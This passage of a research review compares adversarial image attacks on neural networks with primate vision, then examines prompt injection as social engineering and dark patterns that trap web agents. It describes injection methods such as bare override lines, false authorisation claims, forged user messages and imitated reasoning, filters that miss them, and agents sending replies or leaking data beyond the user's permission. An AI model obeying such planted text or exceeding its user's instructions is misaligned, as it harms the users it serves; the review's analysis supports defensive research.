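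Traces of visible features could have leaked into the perturbations, so in a second version the researchers gave each category a fixed wrong label. All the frogs, for example, were labelled as ships. A network that had learned the visible shapes would then call ordinary frogs ships and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7 per cent. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they got 62.0 per cent on the first and 33.4 per cent on the second.

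This also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably pick up similar faint patterns, so an attack that changes those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

But some attacks work differently. Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way from different random starting points. A new network trained on these examples learned essentially nothing, scoring 11.3 and 7.8 per cent in the two versions of the test. These attacks exploit accidents of a single network, which Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs". By their measure, about 40 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary network were close to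 this type when changes were limited to 3 levels, but almost none were when the limit was 8. Larger attacks mostly rewrite predictive patterns instead.

The pattern explanation applies only partly to brains. A brain trained only to name photographs might come to rely on the same faint textures. But people learn to see for many purposes, in changing light and from changing positions, so a texture that disappears when a cloud passes is of little use to them. If that is the main difference, the networks' weakness comes more from what they learn and are rewarded for than from how they are built. People may still rely slightly on some of these patterns, which would fit the small effects on their choices between two versions of one photograph.

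### Too many features for the space

A more recent explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), is that attacks exploit the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units, which is called superposition. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the picture corresponds to the target feature. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear classifier, applied to features instead of pixels.

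Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on tiny networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Changing how often features occurred together changed the amount of superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it, with one clear exception when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could show only this effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly, because nobody can yet count the features in such a network or adjust its superposition at will.

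Crowding of this kind is common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of an image network that distinguishes 1,000 labels using 512 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis can also account for the mislabelled frogs, since a perturbation made of interfering useful features would still carry useful information. The relabelling experiment is therefore consistent with both their explanation and that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi combines the two explanations, arguing that adversarial training makes a network stop using its brittle features, which interfered most, and so leaves fewer features to pack in.

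A brain that had to represent more things than it has neurons would also have overlapping representations that interfere with each other. But Gorton and Lewis experimented only on artificial networks, and how much the representations interfere matters more than whether they interfere at all.

### Mistakes close to every noisy picture

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples need no special cause. If a classifier sometimes errs when random noise is added to a picture, it must also err on some pictures close to the original, because of how distances work when a picture has thousands of values.

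Treat each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per value. Adding random noise to a photograph moves it to a random point on what is nearly a sphere around the original. Suppose that a flat boundary cuts off the part of this sphere where the classifier is wrong. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1 per cent of the surface must pass very near the centre. If the noise in each value has standard deviation *σ* and the classifier errs on a fraction *μ* of noisy pictures, the distance from the original to the nearest error is

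*d* = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

where Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *μ* of the area to its left. For *μ* = 0.01 it is −2.33, so noise with *σ* = 0.1 gives a distance of about 0.23. In small colour pictures with 3,072 values, the noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. An error rate of 1 per cent at distance 5.54 thus implies an error more than 20 times closer.

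The boundaries of real networks aren't flat, but in the several networks that Ford and colleagues measured, the nearest errors were roughly where the formula predicts. Adversarial training also reduced errors in noise, and training on noise gave some protection against attacks. But adversarial training made one network for handwritten digits resist small attacks without improving its performance in noise.

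Ford and colleagues also use a theorem showing that, even without a flat boundary, at least half of all noisy versions of a picture lie within the distance *d* of an error. The theorem places no condition on how the classifier works, so it would seem to apply to people too. The distance grows very slowly as the classifier improves. If someone misread only one in a billion noisy versions of a picture, at least half of the versions would still lie within about 0.6 of one they misread, again with *σ* = 0.1. By comparison, switching a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73.

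The theorem does not prove that people have many adversarial examples. It assumes that a fixed set of pictures produces errors, but people often err because their attention lapses, and they might answer correctly if they saw the same picture again. It also concerns pictures that are already noisy. For clean pictures, the evidence is the measured distances, which come from networks. Finally, an error can exist even if no one can find it. Still, given the theorem, the burden of proof is on anyone who holds that human vision has no errors of this kind.

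### Recordings from monkeys

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for sensitivity to tiny image changes in the brain, in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. They couldn't calculate the worst perturbation for a living neuron, so they fitted a network to imitate the sites. They attacked this network, showed the monkey the resulting pictures, and used the recorded responses to improve the network overnight, repeating the process over six days.

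The researchers measured each site's sensitivity by taking the largest change in response that a perturbation caused and dividing it by the normal variation in the site's responses to ordinary photographs. They did the same for single units near the output of artificial networks. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The comparison favours the monkey because the researchers had full access to the networks but only a model of the brain, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than the measured one.

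The perturbations were tiny. At length 1, 50 people who saw two pictures in quick succession were 51 per cent accurate at judging whether the pictures were identical, where guessing would give 50 per cent. At about length 2.5, a site that normally responded weakly to dogs responded to an altered picture of a dog as strongly as to pictures from its preferred category. At length 10, altered pictures made sites fire 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for pictures from their preferred categories.

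This looks paradoxical, since people and monkeys don't seem to see the world changing with every slight alteration. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less robust than people assume, or that a later stage may correct the errors, perhaps by pooling many neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) added to the puzzle by using nearly imperceptible changes to raise the activity of chosen sites in three monkeys while mostly leaving the neighbouring sites alone. They suggest that many different states of these neurons may correspond to the same percept, but they didn't test what the monkeys perceived.

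In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) compared neurons, behaviour and networks on one task. They altered human faces towards monkey faces and the reverse, and estimated how much change was needed to switch half of the answers. Networks switched at less than a hundredth of the change that people needed, but the researchers measured change by its average square, which enlarges the ratio. After taking the square root, people needed a typical change of about 27 brightness levels per pixel value to see a human face as a monkey's, and networks needed about 1.4, a ratio of about 19. In the opposite direction, the ratio was about 11. Yuan and colleagues warn that even this probably overstates the difference, because finding the best attack on a network is much easier.

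Perturbations that Yuan and colleagues designed to fool a collection of networks had almost no effect on people or on the monkeys' neurons. Those designed with a network fitted to monkey neurons worked far better, and at the largest size the best version made people see a monkey in 64 per cent of altered human faces. People were easier to fool than networks when the researchers altered patterns of noise to look like faces. People reported faces after very slight changes, while networks failed to report them even after changes larger than pasting in a face would require. The networks had a harder test, since "human face" had to score higher than a thousand other labels, and the instructions had told people to look for faces. But people's habit of seeing faces in clouds and electrical sockets probably also contributed.

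### Is the difference in the eye or in the training?

Guo and colleagues compared recorded monkey neurons with units from an ordinary and a robust version of the same network design, ResNet-50. The ordinary version's units were about ten times more sensitive than the neurons. Adversarial training alone made them slightly less sensitive than the neurons, without adding an eye, feedback connections or a body, so single units can be as resistant as neurons without a brain-like architecture.

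Tiny changes still affect people's behaviour less than they affect networks' outputs, and several features of biological vision might explain why. One is that the eye sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. Blurring or ignoring the surroundings reduces the number of values an attacker can use. In the linear example above, discarding three quarters of the picture would cut the shift from about 12 to 3, if the weights stayed the same. An attacker could still alter the region at the centre.

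Feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of the visual system back to earlier ones, could make the correction that Guo and colleagues suspect. Feedback takes time, so people should become harder to fool the longer they look. The human evidence is mixed. Extra time largely protected people from perturbations made with ordinary networks but hardly protected them from those made with a robust one.

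People also learn by watching solid objects move and by moving their own heads and eyes. Crawford and colleagues ran experiments that hint at what this might contribute. They flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked pictures, much as a change of viewpoint and light might. The network returned to the original label for about 86 per cent of the attacks that exploited accidents of one network. Standard attacks, which mostly rewrite predictive patterns, still worked 95 per cent of the time. The network had been trained with these same alterations, so the test doesn't show what it would learn from a life among moving objects. It does suggest that looking again from a slightly different angle removes only part of the problem.

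Other researchers have built features of the eye and brain into networks. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues placed a model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, in front of ordinary networks, and reported that it made them more robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) identifies random variation in responses, like that of real neurons, as a surprisingly effective part of such designs. If a network's response to a clean picture already varies widely, its response to a slightly altered picture falls within the same range, and later layers cannot reliably tell the two apart. However, the variation lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Random variation also made networks that process sound more robust.

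Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a filter that imitates the electrical links between neighbouring light-sensitive cells, which smooth the signal before it leaves the retina. They put this filter in front of three networks. After additional training with noise, the combined systems got 69 to 85 per cent of attacked pictures right. These scores may overstate their robustness, because two of the three did better against the stronger attack than against the weaker one, which probably means the stronger attack failed to find changes that would have fooled them.

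When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a series of network layers, so that an attacker could calculate through it, the protection disappeared. The filter had hidden the direction of the best attack without removing the weakness. They point out that the brain sends no signals back to the retina, and suggest that this helps to protect it. But an attacker can run the calculation on any good copy of the retina, as they did on their model, without access to the victim's own nerves.

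Hidden weaknesses of this kind have misled researchers many times, and a dispute from 2024 shows that attackers can make mistakes too. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan had proposed a defence that combines predictions from many layers of a network. The network receives a picture at several resolutions at once, somewhat as an eye takes in both a blurred whole and a sharp centre. Jie Zhang and colleagues then reported an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack code had exceeded its own limit on how much a picture could be changed. Each round started from the result of the last, so an allowed change of 8 levels could grow to 160 over twenty rounds. Zhang and a co-author acknowledged the error.

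With the budget enforced, Fort measured an accuracy above 20 per cent on a test with 100 categories. The figure is preliminary, and Fort, who co-invented the defence, tested a stronger version than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked. The result suggests that combining resolutions gives some real protection, but it isn't evidence of anything close to human resistance.

Changes to training have a firmer record of improving robustness, though a limited one. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.7 per cent of small pictures correctly under attack at a budget of 8 levels, while an adversarially trained version classified 61.6 per cent correctly. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent, and at 16 levels the adversarially trained version's accuracy was only 14.2 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had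 already reached about 74 per cent at 8 levels in 2024, but Crawford and colleagues' results show that training can make a fixed design much more robust, and that the benefit shrinks quickly once attacks exceed the budget used in training.

Changing the training photographs alone does less. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a set of photographs to contain mainly the features a robust network uses. A new network trained on these in the ordinary way gained some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy was 42.2 per cent under attacks of 3 levels but 2.0 per cent at 8. The new network had apparently found brittle patterns in the rebuilt photographs too. A learner's weaknesses therefore depend both on its examples and on how it processes them, and architecture may still affect that processing.

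All these comparisons are limited because researchers cannot design attacks directly on the human brain and have to use substitutes. There is also little data on how people respond to the strongest modern attacks. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed an audience two pictures that had fooled the multi-resolution defence within the 8-level budget, a house altered towards "road" and a sea altered towards "mountain". Given a short list of labels, most people chose the same wrong label as the network. An informal test with two pictures proves little, but the result fits the stronger evidence that attacks on robust networks also change what people see.

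Guo and colleagues proposed a better test, in which researchers would apply the same method to people by fitting a model to their answers, attacking the model, showing people the results, and repeating the process. In the monkey experiment, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model's imitation improved. Existing estimates of human resistance come from attacks that were refined much less, so they may be too high by an unknown amount.

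## Is prompt injection a form of social engineering?

A prompt injection is written in words that anyone who can see them can understand, whereas an altered photograph fools a network through changes that mean little or nothing to a person. This makes prompt injection look more like ordinary trickery, and some security specialists now treat it as a kind of social engineering. Others still class it with attacks on databases. Choosing between the two comparisons requires knowing how a language model receives text.

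### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a shop runs an assistant on a language model. The developer has written rules for it, such as never giving out customers' addresses. A user asks for a summary of a product page, where somebody has planted a line of instructions for AI assistants. The rules, the request and the planted line come from people with very different authority, but the model receives them together.

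1. The shop's software joins the developer's rules and the user's request into one text, and puts a marker in front of each part to label its source.
2. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes the whole sequence to the model.
3. The model outputs a request to fetch the page. The software fetches it and adds its text to the end of the same sequence, behind a marker for material from tools.
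4. The model continues the sequence one token at a time, and the user sees this continuation as the answer.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the model produces an answer. In each of several dozen layers, the model computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. The state at one position can draw on the states at all earlier positions, and the answer comes from the state at the last position. The rules, the request and the page therefore all feed into the same calculation, because the model has to draw on the page to summarise it.

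The markers began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, recall that an early language model might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because it only continued the text. Users got answers by writing prompts as a dialogue with labelled speakers. Developers later replaced these labels with special markers that only the software can insert, and added new ones as products needed them, such as markers for the model's private reasoning and for web pages.

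The markers also came to carry authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking several AI companies describe in their documents. Rules from the company that trained the model come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Web pages, emails and uploaded files have no authority, so the model should use them as information but never obey instructions in them. In principle, the planted line on the product page should have no effect, whatever its wording.

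But the software doesn't enforce this ranking. Developers train models to follow it, with uneven results. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in the data format JSON. They put one instruction in the developer's rules and the other in the user's message. When there was no conflicting instruction, every model complied at least 94 per cent of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed the developer's instruction ranged from 10 to 96 per cent across models.

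As a control, the researchers put both instructions in the user's message. When the developer's instruction came with the developer's marker instead, three models followed it more often than in the control, three followed it less often, and two followed it about as often. One of those two has an input format with no separate place for the developer's rules, so the software pastes them into the user's message. The conflicts were harmless ones about format and style, and most of the models were small. *Control Illusion* (2025) had already reported that models handle even simple formatting conflicts inconsistently.

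Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the internal states of the model that followed the developer least. They could use these states to predict which instruction would win with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent from the type of conflict and the style of wording alone. On four of the conflicts, they shifted the states in a calculated direction while the model wrote its answers, and the developer's share of wins rose from 13 to 53 per cent. The developer's priority in this model is therefore a matter of degree, and other influences on the same states can strengthen or weaken it.

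### Why databases were easier to fix

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor might type a quotation mark and some extra conditions into a name field. The database takes the quotation mark as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command. Kellogg's *Application Phishing* explains the defence, called a prepared statement or parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a blank for the name, and the database treats whatever the visitor types there only as a name to search for.

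In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns against treating the two attacks the same way. He writes that SQL injection dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Programmers could fix it because a database engine handles commands and data differently, which gives them a boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to prefer instructions from certain sources, or marking a passage as data, is an attempt to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and he worries that those who expect a complete fix will build unsafe products in the meantime.

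David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges. The term would also fit the refund clerk, who can move the shop's money when the caller cannot.

Some specialists still use the older classification. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, puts prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection and confused-deputy attacks. This is reasonable if the category describes what goes wrong, since in every case untrusted input changes what a system does. David C's objection concerns only the remedy.

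*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of this separation and a way to estimate it from a model's answers alone. Damianakis and Psounis report that, by such measurements, widely used models don't reliably separate instructions from data.

However, the lack of a hard boundary doesn't make all models equally vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through text in emails, web pages and code. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models read a single sequence of tokens, so that alone can't explain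 the seventeenfold difference, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute mainly to model family and training. Still, every model failed some of the time, as we would expect from David C's argument.

### Orders and false stories

The simplest injection is a bare override, a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and do something else, with no reason or claim of authority. This has hardly any human counterpart. A clerk who opened an unsigned letter saying only "ignore your manager and refund the sender" would probably throw it away. The nearest equivalent may be the children's game Simon Says, in which players obey orders they know they should ignore, but they do so in haste, and the orders are only for trivial movements.

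A false story can make a harmful act look authorised, as when a caller falsely says that a supervisor has approved a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Many legitimate emails contain instructions, so the danger depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An assistant that ignored all such statements would be safe from this lie but would also ignore genuine approvals.

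OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a shift from direct instructions to social engineering. Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting AI agents, which often followed them. As models improved, attackers began to add social engineering, and OpenAI considers attacks that use it the most effective in real use.

OpenAI's example is an email from 2025 that outside researchers reported. It opens as a friendly follow-up to a meeting the previous week and lists plausible personnel tasks. It then states that the recipient's AI assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about hiring and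 check every relevant source.

The false authorisation is a con artist's device, but the email is written to deceive software and gives it orders. A human employee might well find it odd for a colleague's message to say what an assistant may do.

OpenAI argues that detecting such emails with a filter is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results support this. They wrote thousands of pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the user's assistant had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a filter from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two types apart from the email alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta had trained the filters to spot typical attack phrases, and these emails contained none.

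OpenAI gives no figures for the shift, but Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 injection texts by how they work. They found social engineering, such as claimed authority or urgency, in 29 per cent of texts from standard test collections and 67 per cent of texts from a competition where people could adapt their attacks to a defended email assistant. This fits OpenAI's account of what attackers do when simple methods fail. But almost every text in both groups also contained a direct command, so the attackers were adding social engineering to commands, not replacing them. Imitations of trusted sources and disguised wording were also more common in the competition texts.

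These figures count attempted attacks, and only about 2 per cent of the attempts in such competitions succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis also examined 13 incidents publicly disclosed from 2024 to 2026, and found social engineering in only two. They warn that this set is small and biased, and that an attack's success often depended on how the attacker hid or delivered the text. Dziemian and colleagues sorted their competition's attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, which used fake reasoning steps, worked 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 3.2 per cent for all attempts, so no strategy stood out by much, although most attempts combined several. There is good evidence that attackers now use false stories more often, but not that these stories work much better than other methods.

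Prompt injection and social engineering appear to exploit different weaknesses. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model play con artists in long conversations with AI agents that controlled a simulated user's money and data. They then repeated each con with text meant to override the agent's instructions mixed into the con artist's messages. On the Chinese-language tasks, the added text raised the con's success rate from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9 to 42.5 per cent against GPT-6. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent, perhaps because the crude orders made the con easier to detect. Of the 11 models, eight became easier to exploit and three became harder.

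When the developer's rules included safety instructions, plain cons succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 0.6 per cent of the time, but cons with override text still succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time. A model that resists lies can therefore still follow bare commands. The cons were simulated and one model played all the attackers, so the exact rates could differ with human con artists, but the contrast is large.

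Some attackers already write separate texts for people and machines. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email gave the recipient a password-protected attachment and its password. It also contained hidden text that could help deceive the recipient by making their AI assistant present the message as genuine or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how common such emails are.

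### Who is speaking?

People resist bare overrides through source tracking, which means noting who said something and what authority that speaker has. They hear a manager's order and a stranger's order through the same ears, whereas a database keeps commands and data apart. An actor who reads the line "leave the room" in a script doesn't leave, because the actor knows that the line belongs to a character, even though the same words would be a command if somebody else said them.

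Source tracking relies on clues such as a voice, a signature or a letterhead, any of which can mislead. A forged letterhead makes a stranger's demand look as if it came from head office. People who fall for it correctly recognise the demand as a command but attribute it to the wrong sender, so they have not confused commands with data.

The markers that indicate where a language model's text came from should be more reliable than a letterhead, because the software inserts them and someone writing a web page normally can't forge them. To test whether models use these markers, Ye and colleagues put passages of ordinary web text behind five different markers in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal states. Since the passages were otherwise identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

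They then removed the markers from one short conversation about gardening and applied the probe. The model's private reasoning still scored 83 per cent as reasoning, almost the same as with the correct marker. When they put the whole conversation behind a user's marker, the reasoning still scored 85 per cent. In a broader test, they put users' messages from 200 real conversations behind the marker for tool material and gave them to four models. These messages still scored 76 to 88 per cent as the user's words, and never more than 20 per cent as tool material. Inside the model, writing style had much the same effect as a marker, and a larger effect when the two conflicted.

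A clerk would make the same mistake by opening a stranger's envelope, seeing head office's letterhead on the letter inside, and filing it as an order from head office. The clerk relies on the letterhead even though the envelope is the better evidence of where the letter came from. People make this mistake too, so the difference is one of degree. But a good clerk can learn to check the envelope first, whereas the reliable clue had little influence on these models even where it was plainly present.

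An agent is also more likely to obey an injected command when it mistakes the command for the user's words. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same harmful command in 212 wordings and hid it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They sorted 1,000 attempts by how strongly the command registered as the user's words. The agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest. The wordings could also have affected obedience in other ways. A stronger test used text that imitated a model's own reasoning to justify requests that the model should refuse. Removing the typical style of that reasoning but keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

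Other experiments complicate the claim that the problem lies in recognising the source. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes of the models' internal states separated the two groups well, but the models' answers often did not. In a pilot study, the two commercial models that had written the AI messages recognised at most 7 and 14 per cent of their own. Authorship isn't the same as authority, but the result shows that a model can contain information about a text's origin without using it. A model's internal states might therefore indicate that an order came from a web page, and the model might still follow it.

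*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that models' internal states registered conflicts between developer and user more strongly than conflicts between social cues such as authority or consensus. However, the models consistently resolved only the social conflicts. A claim of rank in the text would therefore influence them more reliably than actual rank in the developer's scheme.

Even perfect source tracking would not be enough to defeat a false story. Suppose an assistant correctly notes that a colleague wrote an email, and the colleague falsely claims that the department head has approved a refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a short proof for such cases. Imagine two situations that look identical to the assistant, one in which the approval is real and one in which it is a lie. Whatever the assistant's policy, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. Then

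- the lie succeeds with probability *p*
- the assistant wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*.

When an assistant can't tell false claims from honest ones, the share of false claims it pays and the share of honest claims it refuses always add up to 1, so a stricter policy only exchanges one kind of error for the other. An assistant that pays 10 per cent of such claims refuses 90 per cent of the honest ones. It can reduce both errors if it finds a way to tell the claims apart, for example by asking the department head. The proof doesn't establish how often an assistant will lack any means of checking. It uses no fact about language models, so it applies equally to a clerk. For attacks that rely on a false story, the proof is the best argument that prompt injection and social engineering are the same problem.

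### Is the model deceived?

Deceiving a person means causing them to believe something false, usually on purpose. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but for the comparison it is enough that the attacker causes the model to represent something false, and that this representation leads to the harmful act.

One of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments comes close to social engineering. The user's instructions to an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't allow it to send anything. Emails that merely claimed authorisation got it to send a reply in 0.67 per cent of cases, and in one such case it identified the email as a prompt injection in its written reasoning. A second model then rewrote the emails repeatedly, learning from each failure, and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. In its reasoning,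 the assistant now described the user's permission as "explicitly stated". The same emails worked on three other models in 63 to 93 per cent of cases. The action was only an unrequested reply, so these rates may not hold for more harmful actions.

If a clerk had reasoned like this, we would say the clerk had been deceived. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its action, but here the action changed along with the account of who had given permission.

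Some failures occur without a lie. In the paired emails, the older model Llama 3.3 sent a reply without the user's permission 54.0 per cent of the time when the email claimed authority, and 49.8 per cent when it made no such claim. The false claim added little because the model often exceeded its instructions without it.

Bare overrides are harder to classify. If a model registers that an order comes from a web page and obeys it anyway, it has made no factual mistake and nobody has deceived it. If it registers the order as the user's, it is mistaken about the source, even though the attacker stated nothing false. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the second case is more common, since agents rarely obeyed orders that registered only weakly as the user's.

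Their experiments with imitated reasoning also show a difference from human victims. Text that justified a forbidden request with an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible reasons. A con artist's story usually has to make some sense, because the victim thinks about it. Ye and colleagues argue that the model accepted the text without scrutiny because it processed the text as its own earlier conclusion. The text misrepresented whose thought it was, and a person reading a stranger's letter would hardly ever mistake its contents for their own thoughts.

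Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) compare language models to hypnotised people in *Automatic minds*. They argue that both respond automatically, monitor themselves poorly and depend heavily on immediate cues. Hypnotised people also make more errors about where their memories came from, and may confuse imagined events with real ones. This resembles the models' confusion about sources, but the review reports no experiment comparing the two and describes one of its own parallels as "useful, if imperfect". Models are also capable of some monitoring. When instructed to report suspicious content, Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections in a large set of emails. And a hypnotised person normally knows who is giving the suggestions and has agreed to listen, whereas a successful injection often depends on the model mistaking a stranger's words for its user's.

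## Do the same tricks work on people and on AI agents?

Attackers write prompt injections for machines, whereas companies designed dark patterns to mislead people, long before AI agents could shop online. An agent that buys flowers or books a ticket now encounters the same preselected extras and false countdowns as a person would. Researchers can therefore show people and agents the same page and count how often each does what the designer wanted.

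### One set of traps for both

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 700 web tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under 30 dollars. Each task contained a dark pattern, for instance a premium shipping option that was already ticked. The researchers built 600 tasks with the help of AI models and saved the other 100 from live websites. Every task could be completed without falling for the trap.

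Two hundred people recruited online received the same instructions as the agents and were not told about the traps. On the built websites, the traps caught people in 31.0 per cent of attempts and agents in 59.6 to 78.5 per cent, depending on the agent. On the saved websites, they caught people in 33.4 per cent of attempts and agents in 55.0 to 71.4 per cent. A trap counted as successful if it produced the unwanted result, even if the user also got the flowers.

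The dark patterns caused nearly all of the failures. To check whether the agents were simply bad at using websites, Cuvin and colleagues removed the dark pattern from each built page and left everything else alone. Every agent then completed at least 98.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.6 to 36.5 per cent with the dark patterns in place. People's success rate was 100 per cent without them and 81.0 per cent with them.

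The gap between people and agents varied with the type of trap. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for each type on the built websites, with the range across six agents.

| Type of trap | What it does | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | adds an item or a cost without asking | 54.5 | 50.0–86.2 |
| Obstruction | makes the user's preferred option hard to reach | 44.0 | 85.7–100 |
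| Forced action | presents an unrelated step, such as opening an account, as compulsory | 33.8 | 45.5–72.2 |
| Misdirection | steers with colours, guilt or confusing wording | 23.3 | 47.4–65.6 |
| Urgency | invents a deadline or a shortage | 22.7 | 50.0–87.5 |
| Social proof | invents popularity or praise from other customers | 17.7 | 60.0–94.1 |

The gap between people and agents was widest for false signs of popularity, such as a claim that forty strangers are looking at a product. These fooled fewer than one person in five but most agents. The gap was narrowest for items secretly added to the basket. More than half of the people missed these, and the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's model o3, did about as well as people. Shoppers who miss an added item have failed to notice it, while those fooled by a popularity claim have noticed it and believed it. People were much better at ignoring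 such claims than at spotting extra items, while most agents were bad at both.

A warning in the web address made little difference to one agent. Cuvin and colleagues ran the model GLM-4.5V on the same pages under different addresses. The traps worked in 66.7 per cent of attempts under a neutral address, and in 65.0 per cent under one that openly described an evil website trying to trick the visitor. The researchers didn't run this test on people.

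### Were the better models easier to fool?

Cuvin and colleagues found that the traps caught more capable models more often. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the smallest model was caught in roughly 40 per cent of attempts and a model 24 times as large in 73.7 per cent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to reason more before acting, the rate rose from about 38 to 71.2 per cent. For o3, it stayed between 67 and 70 per cent at every reasoning setting.

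However, a weak agent may escape a trap only because it never gets that far. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7 per cent of its tasks. The paper gives two figures for how often the traps caught it, 38.5 and 43.8 per cent. Even with the lower figure, at most 50.2 per cent of its attempts (11.7 + 38.5) ended in success or in the trap, and the trap caught it in at least 77 per cent of those (38.5 / 50.2). For the largest model, that share is between 74 and 100 per cent. The smallest model may therefore have been just as likely as the largest to fall for the trap when it reached it.

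Reasoning can still do harm. In one task, an agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that Air Fryer B would soon be gone forever. With little room to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With 64 times as much room, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might indicate a worthwhile product and chose Air Fryer B. In another task, an agent correctly identified a double negative as a deceptive pattern, worked out what it meant, and still gave the answer that let the website share the user's data.

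These are single examples, but they show that recognising a trick isn't enough to avoid it. The agent also has to disregard the trick's content in every later step.

### A comparison that came out level

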